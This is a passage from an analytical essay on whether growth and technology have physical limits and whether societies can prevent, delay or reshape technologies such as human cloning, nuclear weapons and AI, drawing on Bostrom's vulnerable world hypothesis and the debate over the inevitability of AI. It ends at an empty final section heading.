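The conclusion hardly depends on the number of atoms. If there were a million times as many, an economy growing 2 percent a year would reach the limits about 700 years later. Growth of 1 percent a year would roughly double the time available, to a little over 16,000 years. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limits within about 250 years.

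Energy would run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, people would need the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. They could get more out of each unit of energy, but physics limits that too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

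1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's bound in 2012 with a microscopic bead that a laser held in one of two positions, representing a 0 or a 1. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat came to the bound, but the average heat did not fall below it.

The bound leaves plenty of room for improvement. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If it performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as Kurzweil estimated, and each one erases a single bit, the minimum power needed is about 0.06 milliwatts. Computers could then do the same work with about 350,000 times less energy than a brain. But an economy that relied on this improvement alone to grow by 2 percent a year would use it up in about 640 years. Cooling the computers to 3 kelvin would lower the bound a hundredfold and add about 230 years, ignoring the energy needed for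 cooling. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle do better, although correcting their errors would still require some erasure.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, derive a more general limit from the speed of light. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Cubic growth has an annual rate of 3 divided by the number of years elapsed, which is 0.3 percent after 1,000 years and 0.003 percent after 100,000. The speed of light therefore rules out steady percentage growth but does not by itself set a ceiling. They add that on much longer timescales the expansion of the universe would make the total reachable matter finite, if the standard model of cosmology is correct.

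### Whether value needs matter

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib in 2009 that "Economics is about value, not matter." He argued that if people accept virtual goods as substitutes for physical ones, everyone could preside over a simulated utopia where growth could continue. He is right that growth doesn't have to use more atoms, as the improvement in smartphones shows.

Hanson replied by asking how good such a life would have to be. In his example, if there were one person per atom, growth by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ would require each person's living standard to be 10¹⁴⁰ times today's. He imagined someone at subsistence level who is averse to risk, valuing income by its square root. This person can take a guaranteed twentyfold rise in income, or can roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the higher living standard only if every die shows a 1. If that standard were 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence,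 the person should prefer the dice. Hanson doubts that any experience could be worth such a gamble to a human being.

Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, makes even more generous assumptions. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy became a person for whom every second was that good. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach this level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, the economy would have to become about 20 billion times more valuable still.

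Karnofsky acknowledges that his argument doesn't prove endless growth impossible. But if people learned how to arrange matter to produce so much value, he would expect them to approach the best arrangement quickly rather than improve by 2 percent a year for thousands of years. Official statistics might keep rising anyway, because they chain together year-to-year comparisons, but his argument is about people really getting 2 percent more of whatever they value each year.

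Caplan's objection makes it hard to say where the limit to growth is, but it only weakly supports endless growth. Virtual worlds and the minds that enjoy them need computers or brains, which need energy. Growth could continue forever only if the value people get from a fixed amount of computation also rose forever.

### Unlimited explanations

The physicist David Deutsch (2011) argues in *The beginning of infinity* that knowledge has no final state because explanations can keep improving without end. He also argues that people with the right knowledge can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of physics don't forbid. His example was a simple nuclear fusion reactor, which was beyond the technology of the time, although physicists were confident that no law ruled it out.

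*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on the book, considers whether this is a tautology, since it seems to say that people can solve a problem if they know how to solve it. The essay answers that Deutsch is claiming that no barrier prevents people from gaining the knowledge. That claim is not a tautology, but it would be very hard to test. If a problem remained unsolved for a million years, Deutsch could still say that nobody had found the right explanation yet.

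In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposed expressing all of fundamental physics as statements about which transformations are possible and which are impossible. If physicists completed such a theory, they could in principle work out what a mature technology could do. They still would not know whether people will achieve it, which is the subject of Bostrom's conjecture.

Deutsch and Bostrom can both be right, because knowledge can keep growing after the important practical capabilities are complete. There are infinitely many theorems, for instance, and most would never lead to a new kind of machine. Deutsch also thinks that values and aims can keep improving, so people would keep finding new problems.

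However, physics may limit how much of this knowledge anyone can hold at one time. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the region people could reach in 100,000 years could in theory store at most 10¹³⁴ bits. A civilisation that had filled its memory could keep learning only by expanding or discarding something. Sandberg and Manheim say their conclusions assume that current physics is not fundamentally wrong, and Deutsch would expect future physicists to correct it somewhere. This is a reason to doubt the exact limit, but only a weak reason to expect no limit at all.

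### Combining old ideas

In *Recombinant growth*, Martin Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes his example of Edison, who combined thousands of possible filament materials with the rest of the light bulb until one worked. Each success then becomes a component for further combinations. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". It keeps expanding because every step into it brings new possibilities within reach.

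The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of components. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, while a thousand make 499,500. If recipes can use any number of ingredients, 232 ingredients allow more recipes than there are atoms in the galaxy. Weitzman concluded that growth depends less on how many new ideas people can generate than on how many they can turn into something usable.

Most combinations are also worthless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) recounts that when the economist George Akerlof heard about these enormous numbers, he asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". People use only the best recipe they have found for a given purpose, so progress depends on how quickly the best one improves.

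Suppose each recipe has a random value that averages 1. In one case the values have no upper limit, but high ones are exponentially rare. In the other, every value between 0 and 2 is equally likely. If people try every possible recipe, the best one has on average the following value:

| Ingredients | Recipes | Best value, no upper limit | Best value, limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 | 1.998 |
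| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 | 1.999998 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 28.3 | almost exactly 2 |

With a limit of 2, the first thousand recipes bring nearly all the gains, and the next trillion add almost nothing. The number of possible recipes can therefore grow without end while useful improvements stop.

Without a limit, the best value rises only with the logarithm of the number of recipes. If the number of recipes people test doubles each decade, the best value rises by the same amount each decade, and the percentage growth rate falls toward zero. Charles Jones shows that steady percentage growth is still possible if the number of ingredients grows exponentially and people evaluate every recipe those ingredients can make. Nobody could do this for long, since even 232 ingredients make too many recipes to test. Good explanations help, because a chemist who understands why a kind of material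 fails doesn't have to test every example.

Jones derives from his model the testable prediction that steady growth requires the number of valuable new ideas each year to keep rising. In an earlier model by Samuel Kortum, a constant number is enough because exceptionally good ideas are common enough to sustain growth. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, which is consistent with Kortum's model. Patents have since risen sharply, as Jones's model predicts, but the rise is doubtful evidence because changes in American law also encouraged patenting. Even a perfect count of valuable new ideas would not show whether useful gains have an upper limit, since growth far below a limit can look the same as growth without one.

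### Stopping short of maturity

Technology could also level off because one approach has reached its limit. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what physics allows. An AI system might lack the data to learn certain skills, or have a flaw that prevents it from finding a better design. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict some chaotic systems, so a mature civilisation would not be omniscient.

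A collapse could end technological progress well before it reached any limit. Bostrom observes that every past collapse was local, and other societies carried on. He finds it hard to think of a global collapse that people would survive but could never recover from. For civilisation to keep collapsing and recovering forever, something would have to bring down every advanced society without ever killing everyone. He expects such a cycle to end eventually, either in extinction or in a civilisation that lasts.

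People might also choose to stop some or all research. Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues in some form, and it would be false if people permanently gave up one important capability while other research went on. By his reasoning, giving up a capability would get harder over time, because progress in other fields would make the forbidden technology easier to develop.

Institutions could make a halt permanent, for example if a world government detected and blocked every attempt to resume research. Deutsch thinks some past societies suppressed change in a similar way. According to Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he cites Easter Island as a society that failed because it was unable to change. The example is weak, since ancient DNA evidence published in 2024 shows no sign that the island's population collapsed before Europeans arrived.

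To people living through it, a long halt in technological progress might look the same as a ceiling, because nothing new appears in either case. They could tell the two apart by resuming research, which could succeed after a halt but would find nothing important at a true ceiling. A government that prevented all such research would also prevent people from finding out whether they had reached a ceiling.

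## Whether a useful technology can be held back

A permanent halt would require each generation to refuse something it could have. Barnett and colleagues think people cannot do this when the technology is valuable enough and their rivals want it too. People have tried to hold back enough technologies to test that claim, but the results depend on whether holding one back means preventing it altogether, limiting who has it, delaying it or changing its form.

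### The argument that refusal only delays

The argument of Barnett and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people can't freely choose what to develop next.
2. Once a technology becomes possible, somebody usually develops it soon.
3. Some technologies bring large, quick advantages that no substitute can match.
4. Some company or country will take such an advantage, and its rivals must follow or fall behind.
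5. Therefore people can delay such a technology but can't prevent it.
6. AI that does whole jobs without human help is such a technology.
7. Therefore somebody will build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave it to others.

They support the second premise mainly with simultaneous inventions. They also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. For the sixth premise, they contrast a person with a vacuum cleaner, who has to be in the room, with a thousand robots, which can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

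The three of them founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The company benefits when people believe the argument, because engineers with doubts about automation may feel less responsible for it if they think it is coming anyway. That is a good reason to check the essay's examples, but it doesn't refute the argument.

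The last step is the weakest. If people can delay a technology, as the fifth step allows, they can do that instead of hastening it or leaving it to others. The first premise also allows more choice than it seems to. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that nothing forces people to develop tools for attacking computers before tools for defending them. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, which are the ones historical cases can test.

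### How competition selects technologies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that would support the fourth premise. In his account, a group can choose its own way of living for a while, but it needs resources to sustain it and has to compete for them with groups that chose differently. If a rival adopts something that makes it richer or stronger in war, the group must adopt it too or risk losing its resources. Scholars who study individual decisions closely tend to conclude that people shape technology, while those who study whole centuries tend to conclude the reverse, and Dafoe thinks both can be right.

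Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that technology only makes new things possible, and that military and economic competition forces people to adopt them. Leaders can usually foresee the consequences of falling behind without first losing a war, much as engineers can test a wing in a wind tunnel without crashing an aeroplane.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gun-making under central control in the 17th century and let it decline. Lords still kept guns in their arsenals and farmers used them to scare animals away from crops, so Dafoe goes too far when he says the Japanese forgot the technology. But Japanese weapons did fall far behind European ones. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded trade. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out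 to learn all it could from Western industry.

Japan's choice lasted about two hundred years, which also shows how slowly the mechanism can work. The sea protected Japan, whereas a country on the open steppe would have had to keep up with its neighbours. Dafoe also thinks military competition has declined a lot in modern times, though governments still respond strongly to the fear of falling behind an adversary. His theory therefore predicts strong pressure only where competition is strong, and it doesn't predict how soon that pressure will come.

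Competition also encourages people to adopt a technology only if it benefits them. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if an AI system would very probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, they have no economic incentive to build it, although they might do so by mistake. This is correct, but it offers protection only if the competitors agree about the danger, because a company that thinks the risk is small will still see an advantage in building the system.

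### Preventing a technology

Human cloning is the best example so far of a technology being held back. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, and Chinese researchers reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid it, though no binding treaty covers the whole world. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even though doing so might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

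Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning appears to be a counterexample, but reply that it would take many decades to bring a meaningful advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. The dates support this, since a country that cloned its best scientists in 1998 would have had to wait until the 2020s for the clones to start work, and they might not have been good at it. The procedure was also unreliable, as Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts. Cloning shows that countries can refuse a technology for three decades when its harm is immediate and its benefit slow, but not that they could refuse one with a quick benefit.

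Scientists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror-image bacteria. The proteins of a mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the amino acids in natural proteins, as a left glove mirrors a right one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward such organisms, warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then cause widespread, deadly infections. They asked researchers not to make the bacteria and funders not to pay for the work.

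The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to make mirror bacteria, so two years of restraint have sacrificed very little. Chemists can also make useful mirror-image molecules without a living cell, which further reduces what is lost by holding back. The case is encouraging because scientists acted before the technology existed, but it doesn't test the fourth premise, since no company or government has yet had to hold back while a rival profited from mirror bacteria.

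### Limiting who has it and how much they use it

Barnett and colleagues prefer nuclear weapons as the test of whether humans can control technology, because nothing else comes close to their power. Nobody stopped them from being built, but nine countries have them today, fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by 1975. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that most were abandoned. South Africa even dismantled six finished bombs.

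Outside pressure or support contributed to many of these decisions. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, whose protection partly substituted for a bomb of their own, but Sweden and Switzerland gave up their plans without a formal alliance. Producing the material for a bomb also takes large plants, which inspectors and satellites can find. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945. This restraint doesn't contradict the claim that someone was bound to build the bomb, but it greatly changed the consequences.

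Nuclear power supports the third premise more directly. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Barnett and colleagues say countries could do without it because they could burn coal, oil or gas instead. France, which has little fuel of its own, still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. But reactors also became very expensive to build, so public opposition doesn't account for the whole decline.

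Biological weapons show that a ban can fail in one country and still hold elsewhere. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

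The United States did not go back to making biological weapons, even after it learned of the Soviet Union's breach. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be very useful in battle. So a rival's breach does not always force others to follow. This case fits the third premise well, because the United States had a substitute.

### Delaying it

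In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium might spread disease. Biologists observed the pause for seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work in the United States, turned the rules into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed most of them within a few years, when the accidents people had feared did not happen.

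Scientists gave up little by pausing some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. By 1978 they had made human insulin in bacteria, and patients could buy it four years later. Few laboratories had mastered the technique at the time, many of them depended on the same funder, and everyone could expect the pause to end soon.

Grace describes a much longer and more harmful delay. From the 1970s until the 2000s, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes about 500,000 deaths a year. Most of those deaths are in poor countries, so a company that developed a vaccine could not expect to earn much from it. Barnett and colleagues claim only that a technology is irresistible when it gives a competitor a large advantage, and a technology can benefit humanity greatly without doing that.

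Even strong incentives can take effect slowly. Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, when bacterial infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She suspects that people often treat any incentive as if it were unlimited and dismiss any delay that isn't permanent.

How long a delay lasts depends heavily on how many groups could end it. Suppose each group able to build something has a 1 percent chance each year of doing so despite a ban, whatever the others do:

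| Groups able to build it | Chance the ban lasts 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 34 years |
| 30 | 0.2% | 4 years |

The first chance is 0.99⁶⁰ and the second 0.99⁶⁰⁰. In both cases refusal only delays the technology, as the fifth step of the argument says, but much else can change in 34 years. Real groups also influence one another. If one stops refusing, the others have a reason to follow, while a shared law or funder can restrain them all at once.

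### Changing its form

The Asilomar rules changed what scientists built as well as when they built it. The rules required some experiments to use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and the geneticist Roy Curtiss bred a strain of *E. coli* for this purpose.

The United States tried something similar with encryption in the 1990s, with much less success. Export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies sold foreign customers software with 40-bit keys. These keys have about a trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student found one in three and a half hours using a network of university computers. In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials unlock encrypted calls, but hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

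Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, the author of a free encryption program called PGP, for about three years but never charged him, and the main limits on exporting encryption lasted until 2000. Barnett and colleagues say instead that the government prosecuted developers and that its efforts collapsed within five years. The export limits left many foreign users with weak software for most of the 1990s. But PGP was free to copy and soon spread abroad, so the limits did not stop anyone determined to have strong encryption.

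Britain's restrictions on the export of textile machinery had failed in much the same way. Samuel Slater, who had learned the business as an apprentice, emigrated in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. China had kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, perhaps because a smuggler needed live silkworm eggs as well as the knowledge.

People can also change a technology's form by developing a substitute, and Drago considers renewable energy the best example. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for decades before either could compete with coal. If he is right, the third premise is weaker than it looks, because whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what people funded twenty years earlier. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the substitute came late and has not replaced the original. Renewables produce about a third of the world's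 electricity, although Drago says it is close to half, and in 2024 the world burned more coal than ever.

Drago wants investors to do the same for AI by backing tools that make people more productive before full automation becomes cheaper. He has a stake in this, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on such tools. Mechanize would reply that these tools still need a person in every room. That argument is strong for cleaning but weaker for work in which customers value a person's judgement or local knowledge. Nobody knows how much of the economy such work will make up once AI is better at both.

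### Technologies that people forget

Restraint can seem rarer than it is, because the dangerous technologies that governments abandon are less well known than the ones they build. Suppose governments seriously considered 100 such technologies, built 50 and abandoned 50. If historians know about 90 percent of those built and 10 percent of those abandoned, they will count 45 built and 5 abandoned. Restraint will appear to have worked one time in ten, when it actually worked half the time.

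Verfassungsblog lists many technologies that were abandoned or delayed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radioactive dust as a weapon, and the Soviet Union also cancelled an early version of the internet. In England, inventors did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

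Lists like this can also exaggerate how often restraint works. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. He was looking for restraint, and nobody has compiled a matching list of technologies that governments feared and built anyway. Many projects ended for reasons that had little to do with caution. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were extremely expensive as well as dangerous.

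AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not have directly affected them. The strep A ban may qualify, but the end of the American biological weapons programme is a doubtful case because officials did not expect to gain much from the weapons.

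Drago's most serious objection is that the argument for inevitability can't be refuted. Whenever people abandon a technology, the argument's defenders can say that its advantage must not have been decisive. They would probably be right about Teller's bomb, since accurate missiles made such enormous explosions pointless. But they need a way to judge the advantage that doesn't depend on whether people abandoned the technology. Researchers could use records from the time to estimate what decision-makers thought they were giving up, and AI Impacts planned to record the value forgone in each case. Barnett and colleagues can also say that they named AI in advance as a technology with a decisive advantage, so they would be proved wrong if the world could automate most work but chose not to for generations.

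Even the more hopeful writers who collect cases of abandoned technologies doubt that AI will be easy to restrain. According to Verfassungsblog, governments and companies have found it easiest to give up a technology when it needed a long programme with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI does not meet the first two conditions, because several competing companies are developing it and selling products at every stage.

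### Individual decisions and cooperation

Other critics of the essay argue that a few people and moments have far more influence on history than the rest. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The critics say that if so much can depend on one person, many such moments over the centuries should make possible histories increasingly different from one another.

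The founders of Mechanize can answer that Petrov may have saved millions of lives without changing which technologies people develop. They can also cite Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition forces societies that drift away from what works to return to it, as it did Japan. This is a good defence of their claim about technology, but it also means the claim leaves out much of what matters, because whether a nuclear war happens is more important than whether nuclear weapons exist.

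Another objection is that societies may become better at acting together, so past rivalry is a poor guide. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that were useful in refrigerators and spray cans but damaged the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists detected new production of one of them. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The states that had agreed to ban biological weapons had no comparable way to catch the Soviet Union violating the ban.

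Defenders of inevitability have two replies. The first is that chemical companies had substitutes to sell, which again fits their third premise. The second is that institutions improve over decades, while AI that can do most jobs may arrive within years. The second reply is more troubling for anyone who hopes for cooperation, but it suggests only that people may not learn to cooperate in time to hold back AI, not that they never could.

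### Whether saying "inevitable" makes it so

Fisher and Severini warn that competitors may race for AGI because they consider it inevitable, and the same could happen with other technologies. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who thought this kind of belief had real consequences among influential people even if technology does not drive history. It may also affect everyone else, since people who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate it. Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to see technologies this way and notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism.

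Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* describes an earlier study of policy documents from China, France, Germany and the United States, all of which presented AI as inevitable. The study found that such stories reinforce themselves, because investments require returns and governments have to keep their promises. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that these stories also narrow the range of policies people consider. Their own evidence is thin, since they analysed only one text from each of three camps. One of those texts, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development, which makes sense only if they can do so.

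Belief makes a difference only under certain conditions. Suppose a company can build a risky technology or wait, and the value of each choice depends on what its one rival does:

| The company's choice | Value if the rival waits | Value if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

If the company thinks its rival will build with probability p, waiting is worth 3(1 − p) on average and building is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so building is better whenever p is above one half. If both companies think the technology is probably coming anyway, both build it, but if both think the other will probably wait, both wait and are better off. In this case, persuading people that the technology is inevitable can cause the companies to build it.

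But if building alone is worth 4 instead of 2, building is better whatever the rival does. Changing people's beliefs about each other then achieves nothing, and only a law, a treaty or some other change in the rewards would help. Barnett and colleagues in effect think that AI is like this. Their critics think it is more like the first case, or that governments could make it so. Neither side has measured the rewards, and companies that worry about safety may value building alone much less than companies that don't.

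Drago also objects that Mechanize has to recruit people for something it considers inevitable. This objection is weak, because someone can be sure that something will happen and still want it to happen sooner, or want to profit from it. Investors who were certain that railways would come still had to hire people to lay the track.

The atomic bomb is a clear example of a technology sped up by a belief about rivals. Physicists who had fled Europe urged the United States to work on it because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with some help from spies inside the American project. Somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, but without the fear of a German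 one it would almost certainly not have been ready in 1945.

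## Arguments for slower, faster and reordered development

Physicists hurried to build the atomic bomb and biologists put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, so people have some influence over when technologies arrive. Some writers want to use that influence to slow development, some want to speed development up, and others think the overall pace matters less than which technologies come first.

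### Institutions that fall behind

One argument for slowing down is that laws and institutions change more slowly than technology, so new technologies do harm before anyone regulates them, and slower development would let institutions catch up. Suppose a technology that needs a new law appears every two years, and a legislature writes one law at a time, taking five years for each. After twenty years there are ten technologies and at most four laws. If such a technology appeared only every five years, the legislature could keep up.

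The argument that slower development gives legislatures time to respond assumes that they start work as soon as a technology appears. Governments often wait for a disaster, and slower development may postpone the disaster along with the response. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it, as biologists did during their pause in the 1970s. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, doubts that people usually need new laws and argues that they mostly adapt to technology through education, changing norms and existing laws.

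In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that even an alert government faces a dilemma, because preventing harm from a technology requires both knowing about the harm and being able to change the technology, which are seldom possible at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 20th century, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the need for change is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

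Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. American health experts warned early, in 1925, that lead in petrol could poison the public, but they lacked proof and the power to stop the companies that sold it. The United States phased out leaded petrol for cars between the 1970s and 1996, so late control is possible, though it came after half a century of exposure.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out badly, rather than slowing all technology down. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect this idea with current work on responsible innovation. His advice supports slowing down mainly when a technology is about to become hard to reverse, for example before a country rebuilds its cities around it.

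### Bostrom's urn of inventions

A society can correct its mistakes only if it survives them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks that people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and that they can't uninvent a technology once they have it.

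Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

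Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have reason to use devastating weapons | A first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Many people gain from acts that each do slight harm | Global warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C |
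| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, disastrous flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The home-made bomb comes from a thought experiment. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If household materials had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists the reason in order to persuade them not to publish. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

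Hidden flaws are also possible. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had also calculated whether it would ignite the atmosphere, and they were right that it would not.

As an argument for slowing down, the hypothesis might run as follows:

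1. The urn may contain a black ball.
2. Today's institutions could not cope with one.
3. Better institutions or defences will take many years to build.
4. Therefore people should draw more slowly until they have them.

The third premise is that protection takes time to build, but the argument works only if people use that time to build it. If they don't, drawing balls more slowly only postpones the disaster. The first premise is uncertain too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. People have made many inventions without destroying civilisation, which is some evidence that black balls are rare. But it is weak evidence about new fields such as the design of viruses, from which people have drawn few balls so far.

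Bostrom thinks that halting all technology is unrealistic and that a permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour holding back particular technologies. Enriching uranium with lasers, for example, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it could also make bomb material easier to produce.

He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much against the first type of vulnerability. Suppose that a weapon would devastate civilisation if enough people wanted to use it, and that the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000 people, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing users prevents disaster only if the threshold lies between the new number and the old one. The chance of that is log 2/log 10,000, or about 7.5 percent.

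### Surveillance as protection and as a danger

Bostrom concludes that being able to survive black balls in general would require much stronger global governance and policing. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers step in when it finds some. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output. Building the system would take years, while instructions for a dangerous technology could spread within days. He therefore suggests that governments could build it in advance and leave most of its powers unused.

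*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that this policy would not help even if the urn does contain a black ball. Bostrom says only that stopping easy mass destruction in general would require such surveillance, although the post treats surveillance as his recommendation. He does not say whether the protection would outweigh the drawbacks. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government might end political progress if a harmful ideology captured it.

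Governments already use weaker systems in this way. Arnet (2026), in *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress*, describes how Iran used face recognition, internet blackouts and AI to crush protests, killing at least 7,000 people. Arnet also discusses philosophers who define freedom as non-domination. In their view, a slave with a permissive master is not free, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, Bostrom's surveillance system would reduce people's freedom even when governments weren't using it.

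Surveillance also requires people to trust governments with the dangers it is meant to prevent. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. None of this shows that the hypothesis is false. If surveillance were the only protection, people would have to choose between two serious dangers. But these problems are a good reason to look first for protection that governments can't easily turn against their citizens.

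### Giving up some research

Dixon reports in *Manifest Technology* that in 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology a threat to human survival and suggested that scientists might voluntarily give up research in these areas. Joy reasoned that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, while the newer technologies mostly require knowledge, and their products might copy themselves.

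In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would be a better response. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) also called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. These replies are convincing about whole fields, since modern medicine depends on genetics and few countries would give it up, but they are less convincing about a single project. For example, the scientists who warned against mirror-image bacteria in 2024 asked for a narrow form of relinquishment that does not require anyone to abandon biology.

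### Lives lost to delay

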